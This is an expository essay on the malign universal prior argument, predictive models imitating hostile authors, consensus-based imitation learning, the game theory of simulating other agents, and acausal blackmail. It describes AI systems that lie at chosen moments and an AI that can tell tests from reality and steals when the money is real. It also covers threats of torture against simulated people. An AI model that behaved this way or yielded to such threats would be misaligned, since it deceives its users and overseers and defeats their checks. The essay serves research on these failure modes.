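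A critic of Christiano's story objects that the inhabitants of the simulated universe cannot discover which rule reads it. If the underlying machine has 80 instructions that might write output, and each could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules. Nothing inside the simulation provides evidence about which is right, so even very intelligent inhabitants can't guess more accurately than the prior distribution over those rules allows. The critic adds that a sensible civilization would seldom spend resources on a guess so unlikely to succeed.

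Christiano accepts the mathematical point but thinks it doesn't matter. The simulators don't have to guess one rule, because they can send the same message through many channels and ignore those they can't control. They also only have to do better than an ordinary camera, whose builders weren't trying to match any rule. If physics were the Game of Life, the bits on a moving hard drive would be very hard to read, but a civilization that knew the physics could build something much easier to read. This seems a good answer to the claim that the simulators can't have any advantage. Whether they would find the attempt worthwhile depends on their values, about which there is no evidence.

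The blogger nostalgebraist raises the deeper problem that the simulators live in a universe a computer can run, so they can't compute the universal prior or exactly simulate anybody who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation. But people who want answers before a deadline will choose a method that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. The simulators can therefore influence the ideal prior, but nobody uses it, and the practical methods they can study give them hardly any weight.

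The adversaries would also have trouble acting in time. If their simulation contains a predictor that simulates their own universe, then their universe contains a slower copy of itself. By the time they see the predictor read some output, their chance to change that output may be long past.

One reply is that influencing a process doesn't require simulating it completely. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust and exploit those signals without building a copy of the government. Chess programs choose good moves using crude models of their opponents. Steiner offers another solution for a universe that somehow contains a device for consulting the true prior. The simulators run that universe until someone is about to consult the device, then prepare a continuation for each possible answer.

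These replies show that approximate knowledge can be enough for influence, but not that it would be enough in this case. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can have the full guarantee, so a defender of the malign-prior argument has to say which approximation the victims use and show that the simulators would have weight in it.

### Attack or correct belief

If most observers with a predictor's data are in simulations, a predictor that expects the simulators to intervene may be right. Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument for this reason, but he partly changed his mind in April 2025 (Wyeth 2025, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*). The universal prior treats its data as a stream that could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, and doesn't assume that the stream feeds a predictor. It therefore assigns a low probability to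 the data coming from a robot's sensor. A universe whose inhabitants seek out predictors would explain this apparent coincidence, so it gains weight. A person sees no coincidence, because they know that anything making predictions must be part of the world.

Wyeth compares the result to an argument that a thinking being is so unlikely that another thinking being must have created it on purpose. He now thinks the malign-prior argument isn't obviously flawed, but he lists many conditions it depends on. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce life fairly early, and that life must have vast computing power and care about other universes. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

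He also argues that the simulators' weight would fall each time an important decision passed without intervention. Suppose a predictor starts out 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and expects the simulators to intervene at one important decision in 100. Each uneventful decision lowers the odds by 1 percent, so it takes about 1,150 such decisions to bring them to even. In a passage Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai replies that the simulators could keep their total weight from ever falling by replacing old simulations with new ones that match the real world up to the present.

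Kosoy traces the problem to a more general feature of agents built on the universal prior, which judge hypotheses by how simply they describe the agent's own inputs and outputs. This gives the agent a privileged place in the universe. Scientists, she notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), judge a theory by the simplicity of its laws for particles or fields, not by how simply it describes the colours on somebody's retina. In a review beneath Xu's post, she imagines wizards who summon a powerful being to save their world. The being can explain the world's laws, but wonders why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid. It concludes that it is in a simulation focused on itself, and decides to serve the simulators.

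Kosoy's proposed solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has the agent form hypotheses about which computations the universe runs, with no special role for its own inputs. The original version imposed what she calls a bizarre constraint on the agent's values, though she later reported a seemingly satisfactory solution. She also warns that an agent certain its own computations have no side effects might simulate a malign agent that then escapes, without ever having considered this possible.

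Letting a predictor reason about where it exists might create a new weakness. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers aliens who build many predictors and feed them our data, followed by whatever the aliens want our predictor to output. A predictor that reasons about where machines like it exist will conclude that it probably belongs to the aliens. They could even build physical copies of Earth, which the post calls zoos, so giving simulations less weight than real planets wouldn't help.

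Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior is a distraction. He imagines an honest machine that predicts whether a president will later approve of going to war with some aliens. War would be the better choice. But the machine takes into account that civilizations with values like the aliens' may be running millions of simulations of this moment that each take little compute, and that the president in those simulations approves only of surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender is more likely to win approval. The version with the universal prior differs only in that the simulators get their weight from the simplicity of their universe instead of the number of simulations.

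Matolcsi blames the question the people asked, which was about the probability of observing approval when they wanted to know which choice was better. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, and the real one affects a billion times as many resources as each simulated one. The chance of being in the real case is one in a million, but that case accounts for 99.9 percent of the resources at stake. An agent that cares about total consequences should therefore act almost as if it were in the real world, even if it is nearly certain that it isn't.

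This resolves much of the puzzle by showing how a correct belief can lead to a harmful decision. But it requires the agent to know what is valuable. A reply to *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that if an agent learns its values by predicting a human teacher, simulators who corrupt its predictions about the teacher will corrupt its values too.

In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky makes the related claim that a distant superintelligence could run so many copies of an AI that the AI's most likely environment, given everything it can observe, is a simulation. This would affect an AI that cares about the causes of what it senses, such as the intentions of the programmers typing its instructions, if it also models distant superintelligences and expects them to make such copies. The immediate harm would come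 from the AI's own reasoning, since no signal from the superintelligence reaches it.

Arbital recommends keeping most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano replies that this seems futile if humans can already imagine the scenario. He would classify the extreme case, where the AI is 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation, as a failure to learn. After a hundred predictions of intervention that don't come true, a good learner should stop making them. Yudkowsky questions whether the belief is an error, since a superintelligence that could gain from the scheme would really run the copies. If so, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help. (Whether an agent should give in to a simulator's threats is a separate question about blackmail.)

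### Predictors that can't afford to simulate a civilization

Steiner thinks the argument matters little for AI safety because nobody can run the universal prior, and practical methods give no weight to programs they can't run. An AI could still reason abstractly about what simulators might want, but Steiner doubts that it could learn much this way. Beings in a simple universe needn't have simple desires, and without simulating them, it would be very hard to tell which output would serve them.

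Kosoy disagrees and thinks the danger requires only a preference for simple hypotheses, a privileged place for the agent's own data, and enough reasoning power to estimate what simulators would generally want. The danger could therefore extend to neural networks and predictors that penalize running time. *Some problems with making induction benign* likewise suggests that a short, fast program could reason about the chance of being in a zoo without simulating the zoo's builders. A commenter asks how such a program could know what the builders would show the predictor. The objection has merit because the deception works only if the program predicts specific data, which general knowledge of alien motives doesn't supply.

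A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes avoiding the problem by considering only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. This predictor is computable, and it keeps a version of the guarantee about total loss for programs within the limits. Another commenter objects that the time limit excludes full simulations of our universe. That leaves programs that predict well for whatever reason, and one of them might be an efficient reasoner with its own goals that waits for a useful moment to lie.

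The guarantee doesn't rule this out. Suppose the best honest program is 1,000 bits long and predicts the data almost perfectly, so the predictor's total loss is limited to about 1,000 bits. Giving the truth a probability of one in 1,000 at a crucial moment adds about 10 bits of loss, so the predictor could make around 100 such mistakes and stay within the limit. As with the captain's storm forecasts, a few errors can do great harm if an adversary chooses when they occur.

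So for a predictor of modest size, the remaining danger comes from inner optimizers, which any powerful search might find even if the predictor doesn't simulate a universe.

### Predicting text by hostile authors

Language models are a nearer case, because developers first train them to predict text, some of which comes from people and machines with hostile aims. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues imagined giving a model the opening of what looks like a future paper on AI safety and using its continuation as advice. If the model predicts that AI systems will be writing such papers by then, its best continuation may be a paper written by an AI, perhaps to mislead its readers. The model could produce this paper just by predicting accurately, without any aims of its own.

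The risk grows with the quality the user asks for. Suppose that AI systems write 1 percent of the papers a prompt could fit, and that a tenth of those systems are hostile, so one paper in 1,000 has a hostile author. If one in 10,000 human papers and one in 100 AI papers are excellent, about 5 percent of excellent papers have hostile authors. If the user demands a standard that only one in a million human papers and one in 1,000 AI papers reach, the figure rises to 9 percent. Generating many continuations and keeping the best has the same effect, so a harder search makes a hostile author more likely.

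Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking for no more skill than a human author could plausibly have, and writing prompts that make a human author likely. These precautions make the advice less useful. They also become harder to apply as AI systems write more of the world's text, because recently dated text is then less likely to have a human author.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate a malicious author in the first case and a helpful one in the second. But the researchers used further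 training, not just a prompt, and the result doesn't require the model to have simulated an adversary in detail. Most people also use models that have had a lot of training after learning to predict text, so what a model would predict is only a partial guide to what it will do.

### Answering only when hypotheses agree

A predictor that can't identify which of its leading hypotheses are malign could answer only when they agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm for an AI that imitates a human demonstrator. The AI weights each model of the demonstrator's behavior and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it considers the leading models, where a model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all models ranked at least as high, including itself. The AI's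 probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to that action. With whatever probability remains, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose one honest model gives a safe action probability 0.9 and a dangerous action 0.1, and a second honest model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The AI takes the safe action with probability 0.8 and the dangerous one with probability 0.1, and otherwise asks for help. Now add a malign model that gives the safe action 0.1 and the dangerous one 0.9. The AI still takes the dangerous action on its own with probability only 0.1, because the first honest model gives it only 0.1, but it now asks for help 80 percent of the time. If the demonstrator then chooses the safe action, the malign model's weight falls by a factor of nine relative to the first honest model's.

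Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the AI in control. They also prove that the AI's requests for help become rare over time. Their proofs allow for situations that never repeat and mistakes that can't be undone. In a simulated travel agency, the AI chose among 531,441 models of how an agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. In 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

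The guarantee depends on the true model being among the leading ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise setting α well below the true model's starting weight, which the user has to estimate. In the travel agency they set it at 10⁻¹⁴. But if malign hypotheses had the 55-bit lead in the second row of the table above, the honest program would have only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the weight. It would drop out of the leading set, and the remaining hypotheses could agree on a malign answer.

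A smaller α would bring the honest program back, but would also admit many more hypotheses, any of which could cause a disagreement. Kosoy makes this objection to confidence thresholds in general. An AI that pauses at every tiny conflict will always be pausing, and if it ignores small conflicts, a malign hypothesis with an astronomical lead will win. Her objection is decisive if the lead is millions of bits, as Steiner's estimates might allow, but much weaker if the honest program is among the shortest. A reply to *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests a way to shorten the honest program, which is to let hypotheses refer to the predictor's own code while adding almost nothing to their length. An honest program could then find the sensor without a long pointer, by looking for the machine that runs this code.

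Even with the honest program in the leading set, a malign hypothesis can choose when to force a request for help, as Demski pointed out about groups of trained models. It can't do this indefinitely, because it loses weight each time the demonstrator's answer contradicts it, but a single delay may be enough to cause harm in an emergency. The method also needs a demonstrator who can give the right answer when asked. That requirement is reasonable for restaurant recommendations, but the president in Matolcsi's story consulted a machine because nobody knew how the war would turn out.

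## When simulating another agent leaves the simulator worse off

In the malign-prior argument, simulated beings do harm by corrupting a prediction. Even an accurate simulation that nobody has tampered with can leave its user worse off, because other agents may behave differently if they know the user has the result or could get it.

### Being known to know

Good's theorem is about one person deciding alone. Wheeler describes a game, devised by the economist Martin Osborne, in which free information hurts the player who receives it. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left, middle or right, and the world is in one of two equally likely states. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's. (Osborne leaves some of the payoffs variable, and these figures are one case.)

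| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, player 2 chooses left, because middle and right each give her a payoff in only one of the two states and are worse on average. Player 1 expects this and chooses bottom, so both get 2. If player 2 instead learns the state, and player 1 knows this, she will do best with right in state 1 and middle in state 2, whatever he does. Bottom would then give him nothing, so he chooses top, and she gets 0.3 instead of 2.

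If player 2 could learn the state secretly, player 1 would still choose bottom and she would get 3. Learning the state therefore raises her payoff by 1 if she does it secretly, but lowers it by 1.7 if player 1 knows she has learned it. She can also end up worse off without learning anything, because player 1 will switch to top once he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that she knows the state, and if she doesn't, she will choose left and get 0.2. Promising to ignore the information won't help unless he has some reason to believe her, since she would gain by breaking the promise.

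George Akerlof's study of used cars has a similar structure. Buyers stay away because the dealer knows which cars are bad. A warranty can bring buyers back, but Wheeler points out that making the dealer as ignorant as they are would also work.

A well-informed player can also do worse than a badly informed rival. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) considers two players who each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each earns θ, and a player who invests alone earns θ − 1. Suppose θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. Player 1 knows θ, while player 2 gets only a good or bad signal, and the two signals are equally likely when θ is 0.75. At that value, player 1 invests, is alone half the time, and earns 0.25 on average. Player 2 invests only when her signal is good, is never alone when she invests, and earns 0.375 on average. This compares the two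 players, so it doesn't show that player 1 would gain by knowing less.

The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point about threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat works by changing what its target expects, so it has no effect on someone who can't receive it. A shopkeeper who has unplugged his phone won't pay a caller who demands protection money. But a caller who doesn't know that nobody is listening may carry out the threat anyway, so here too ignorance is most useful when others know about it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents might choose not to store new data to gain a strategic advantage. A program whose memory others can inspect could prove its ignorance more easily than a person can.

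### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In Newcomb's problem, the other party is the predictor, who fills the opaque box only if she expects the agent to leave the transparent one.

| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right with probability p, whatever the agent chooses, taking one box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p. Taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). One box has the higher expected payoff if p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one box. Causal decision theory recommends both, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and taking both pays $1,000 more either way. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*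 (Bostrom, 2001) considers a variant in which the predictor may instead wait to see the choice before deciding whether to fill the box. If the agent knew the predictor was waiting, both theories would recommend one box.

People who take one box usually end up richer, but philosophers disagree about whether that makes it the rational choice. Schwarz argues that when both boxes are transparent, taking both is rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Gary Drescher imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box and will advise taking both, whatever is inside.

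An agent that can simulate the predictor can put itself in the friend's position. Drescher described such a case, now called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent's program, but she can reason about its general design. The agent has enough to simulate her and learn what she predicted. It then treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever she predicted. The predictor can foresee this without following the simulation, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

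A weaker agent must choose without knowing the prediction. If it regards its choice as evidence of the prediction, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The stronger agent's extra computing power has cost it $999,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory loses nothing from the extra power, since it would take both boxes with or without the simulation.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a similar game by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an artificial agent each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows that the agent can simulate her. She can safely name 9, because the agent will foresee this and settle for 1. Against an opponent who couldn't foresee her choice, naming 9 would be much riskier, and she might well name 5.

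### A version with proofs

In a formal version of Drescher's problem, the agent and the predictor both reason by searching for mathematical proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions would pay $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor fills the opaque box only if she finds a proof that the agent will take one box.

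One side uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms for set theory that can prove that everything PA proves is true.

Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC, with a limit on the length of its proofs, and the predictor can search all the proofs in PA. ZFC proves that the agent will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. PA proves only true statements, so if it proves that the agent will take one box, the agent will. Conversely, the agent's calculation ends after a limited number of steps, so if the agent takes one box, PA can prove that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box would pay $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either action would pay $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

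With the two systems swapped, the agent can search all the proofs in PA and the predictor runs a limited search in ZFC. Because her search is limited, the agent can work out in PA whether she filled the box. But PA can't prove that ZFC is reliable, so the agent has no proof that her prediction will match its choice. It would therefore take both boxes either way, after proving that this pays $1,001,000 if she filled the box or $1,000 if she didn't. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will take both, so she leaves the box empty.

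The agent that loses has more computing power but weaker axioms. Its loss therefore depends on being able to compute the prediction but not to prove that the predictor is right. One could argue that it should take both boxes, since it can't prove that her prediction is right. That defence is weaker if the agent has good evidence of her accuracy but no proof, as a person facing Newcomb's problem usually does.

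### Running the simulation or being ready to act on it

The predictor responds to the agent's design, so the payoff depends on what she expects as well as on what the agent does.

| Agent | What the predictor expects | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot simulate her, and takes one box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates her and acts on the result | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Would normally simulate her and act on the result, but skips the simulation this once and takes one box | Both boxes | $0 |
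| Simulates her, but is built to take one box whatever it learns | One box | $1,000,000 |

The last two rows suggest that the harm comes from the agent's disposition to act on the simulation's result, rather than from running the simulation. An agent that would normally act on the result gains nothing by skipping the simulation once, and one that reliably ignores the result can run it without harm. The earlier classification counts this as harm from disposition, which Russell and Wefald's rule leaves out.

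The last row assumes that the predictor can tell that the agent will ignore its simulation. A weak predictor may follow an agent's high-level reasoning but not a choice that results from a huge calculation. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever she is unsure, an agent that might do such a calculation can lose the million even if it would have taken one box. Vladimir Nesov, another writer on decision theory, suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to understand it, and then think as long as it liked about other things.

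If the agent's choice is already fixed by the time it runs the simulation, the real decision seems to have come earlier, when the agent or its designer settled how it would respond. One could therefore object that the problem adds nothing to Newcomb's problem. But the agent or its designer then has to choose a policy before doing the thinking that would show which policy is best.

### Using information without being exploited

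An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts. Before the simulation, a policy of taking one box whatever the simulation shows is worth $1,000,000, and a policy of taking both is worth $1,000. The agent picks the first policy and keeps to it afterwards, even when it can see that the box is full.

Another thought experiment, counterfactual mugging, shows how this can leave an agent worse off. Suppose a reliable predictor asks an agent for $100 if a distant digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid had the digit been odd. Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. An updateless agent pays, but an agent that learns the digit is odd and then chooses what is best given that fact will refuse. If the predictor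 can foresee this, the agent that refuses would have received nothing had the digit been even.

The alignment researcher Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that agents face a trade-off between using information and keeping the strategic benefit of not responding to it. Yudkowsky objects in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. In his view, learning can leave it worse off only if some perverse agent accepts a loss to punish it for learning.

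Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, but asks whether it should let its actions *depend* on what it learns. Doing so helps it respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones, and it has to decide in advance, using only its prior beliefs. Suppose that letting an action depend on some fact gains 2.8 in an ordinary situation and loses 28 when someone exploits it, and that the agent can't tell the situations apart. It should use the fact only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is below one in 11. An agent with a prior of 5 percent will therefore use the fact, while one with a prior of 15 percent won't. Before either agent investigates further, it has to decide whether to let its policy depend on what it finds.

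Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that work badly together. Soto disputes the expectation that very intelligent agents will avoid this problem by coordinating well. He argues that greater intelligence reliably helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not with tasks such as beating a copy of oneself. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick one another. He doesn't show which effect will be larger.

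One commenter proposes that an agent should update on its computations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepts that the agent would lose in cases like the one with the digit of pi, but expects these to be rare and suggests that it might protect itself with some other form of commitment. Soto answers that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much, so the commitment might be a bad one. He also doubts that other agents would refrain from exploiting what it had computed. The proposal seems to fail in Drescher's problem too, because the agent learns the prediction by computing it and would then take both boxes.

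### Learning from repeated play

Kosoy instead answers that an agent can learn from experience to take one box. If the agent meets a predictor many times, and the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, an agent that considers a wide enough range of hypotheses will eventually notice that taking one box for a while causes the predictor to fill it. The agent doesn't need an updateless policy, because its choices affect later predictions through ordinary cause and effect.

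Demski replies that this fails if the agent cares too little about later rounds. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now. Taking both boxes once gains $1,000 now and loses about $1,000,000 in the next round, so it pays only if the agent is extraordinarily impatient, with δ below 0.001. But even a patient agent will take both boxes in a round it knows is the last. A predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty in that round, which removes the reason to take one box in the round before, and so on back to the start.

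Kosoy thinks that a very impatient agent should take both boxes, because it prefers money now. Demski disagrees, because if both sides could think before the first round, an agent that predictably took one box would do better even in that round. Kosoy asks how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time, and adds that an agent much stronger than the predictor could compute her prediction and do the opposite. Demski answers that the agent could do this but would have no motive to.

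Kosoy also questions whether Drescher's problem is fair when the predictor is very weak. At the extreme, the "predictor" could be a one-line program that always assumes the worst, with a code comment that labels this a prediction of the agent's choice. No agent should change its behavior because of such a program. Chris Leong discusses fairness in a post listed in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*. Demski agrees that some predictors are too weak to matter, but that doesn't settle the cases where the predictor is weak and still usually right.

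Kosoy describes a repeated version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor sees the agent's internal state at the start of each round and tries to simulate it. She succeeds unless the agent runs programs that need more computation than she has. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that it gets the million if it takes one box and avoids those programs. It can learn this only if it allows that running a program might have side effects, which Kosoy considers the more realistic assumption. An agent that used Russell and Subramanian's model, in which thinking never affects the environment, could not learn it. Kosoy's agent learns from ordinary evidence to treat extra computation as harmful, but it needs many rounds in which it can tolerate mistakes.

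### Games with an option to simulate

The predictor in Drescher's problem follows a fixed rule, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which both players choose strategically. One player can simulate the other, which lowers the simulator's own payoff by c. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and chooses the response that gives the highest payoff. The other player doesn't know whether they have been simulated. The paper analyzes the Nash equilibria of these games, the combinations of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

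In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it steals, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and declines, so neither gains anything. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the company makes the AI steal 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

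Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and protects her from a 7 percent chance of losing $100,000, so it is worth exactly what it costs. If simulation became cheaper, the company would steal less often in this equilibrium, which would benefit Alice, but she wouldn't simulate more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides in any game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can't hurt the simulator.

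Simulation can hurt the simulator in other games, even when it is voluntary and uses no resources. In the following game, the row player can simulate the column player, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses left, which gives her a higher payoff whatever the row player does. He chooses down and gets 2. If he simulates her, she can choose right, knowing that he will see this and respond with up. She then gets 2 instead of 1, and he gets 1 instead of 2. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and paying him to simulate would eliminate the first one.

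He loses out because he will choose whichever response gives him the highest payoff. If she knew that he would choose down whatever the simulation showed, she would choose left and he would get 2. Kovařík and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and acknowledge that doing so limits how widely their results apply. An updateless agent in his position could adopt a policy of always choosing down, but she could also try to commit to right before he committed to down.

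The ability to simulate can also leave both players worse off. In another example, one partner proposes a business that would be worth 100 to each of them, and the second partner would protect the profits with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first partner never tries to steal the money, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison. If simulating her took little effort, he could find out which password she would choose. She foresees the theft and turns down the business, so each misses out on the 100. No simulation takes place in this outcome, because she never sets a password for him to find.

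Working out whether simulation will help can take a great deal of computing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that no efficient method exists for games in general unless some problems thought to be very hard have efficient solutions. In some games, the players do best when simulating lowers the simulator's payoff, but not by enough to deter its use.

### Imperfect and nested simulation

These results assume that the simulator can predict even the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so simulating a robot reveals only how often it will take each action. In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 if the robot cooperates and loses 100 if it steals. The robot's owner, Bob, can then build one that cooperates just over 83.3 percent of the time. If Alice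 simulates it, she will find it barely worth trusting, but her expected gain will be smaller than the cost of simulating. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partially trust the robot, risking less money for a smaller profit. Bob then needs a robot that cooperates about 88 percent of the time to earn her full trust. Less revealing simulation can also be better for both players when the simulated player needs privacy. If the second partner in the password example chose her password at random, this kind of simulation would reveal only that the password was random.

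All these results require that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from reality. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example. An AI that manages a user's money gets a payoff of 1 from investing it and 3 from stealing it. The user first runs the AI once in a simulation and gives it nothing if it steals there. Since the AI can't tell which run is real, it must steal with the same probability p in both. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/4. With two simulations, the expected payoff becomes (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), and the AI does best by never stealing.

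The tests therefore change how the AI behaves as well as catching some thefts. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses similar problems, in which the simulator may run several tests, as benchmarks for algorithms. But an AI that could tell when it was being simulated would invest in every test and steal when the money was real. A user who relied on the tests could then be worse off than one who never trusted the AI.

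When two agents can simulate each other, they risk an endless regress in which each simulates the other simulating it. Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response, but with a small probability cooperates without simulating, so the chain eventually stops. This program can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Unlike the agent in Drescher's problem, it uses the simulation to reciprocate, which gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about programs that read or simulate each other. It also covers programs that have only weighted hypotheses about their opponent's code.

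*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two agents who watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. If the simulated agents can't watch a simulation too, the real ones know they are real and defect. Suppose instead that each simulation contains another, with a 1 percent chance at each level that the chain stops. There are then 99 nested simulations on average, so any given agent is probably in one of them. If each agent cooperates until it sees the other defect, defecting in a simulation would end cooperation at every level above it, including the real one.

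Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, so it also allows unfair outcomes. One agent could insist that it will defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. It could threaten to defect at every later level if the other refuses. The other agent may do better by accepting this than by losing cooperation altogether.

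## Acausal blackmail: threats met only in thought

Agents who are about to meet can threaten each other through simulations, and in theory so can agents who will never meet or exchange a signal. *Acausal trade*, a LessWrong reference page, describes the friendly version, in which two agents each work out what the other wants and do it, although they can't communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Acausal blackmail is the hostile version, a threat that reaches its victim only because the victim models the threatener, who in turn models the victim.

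The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives an example set in 2050, when humanity asks a friendly superintelligence to simulate how history might have gone differently. In half of the simulated histories, a hostile AI turns the Earth into paperclips. When people study this AI, they find that it expects civilizations like theirs to simulate it, and that it is talking to them. It warns that it will eventually be big enough to simulate them in turn, and will torture them if it finds them making too few paperclips. It adds that shutting it down won't help, because something like it will still exist elsewhere, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse. They check its code, see that it would carry out the threat, and start making paperclips.

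The AI also demands that humanity let itself die out, so that every atom can become paperclips. It has predicted that this demand will make producing paperclips without going extinct look like a reasonable compromise to its victims, though they usually agree to extinction too.

The simulated AI is powerless, since the people it threatens can delete it. The danger comes from its counterparts elsewhere, and even they can punish only simulated copies of those people. So the threat gives people a reason to comply only if they care about such copies or suspect that they are copies themselves.

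The idea became notorious in 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it but not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years, which drew more attention to the argument, now called Roko's basilisk.

### What the threat depends on

For the threat to work, all of the following must hold:

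1. Enough threateners of this kind exist to be worth worrying about.
2. The victim models one accurately enough to learn what it demands and whether it would carry out its threat.
3. The threatener predicts the victim's response and makes the punishment depend on it.
4. The victim would give in.
5. Carrying out the threat is worth its cost to the threatener.

A large enough universe might contain almost any kind of AI, including some that would punish people for making paperclips, so opposing threats could cancel. Suppose that complying costs 1 unit, the punishment costs 1 million, and the chance that some AI would punish refusal is one in 100,000. The expected punishment for refusing is 10 units, so complying looks worthwhile. If an AI that would punish compliance is at least 90 percent as likely, complying gains nothing. But if the punishment were a million times worse, the two probabilities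 would have to agree to within one part in 10 million for the threats to cancel. Such close agreement is plausible only if the victim has no evidence favouring either threat. The people in the example have such evidence, because half of their simulations produced a paperclip maker.

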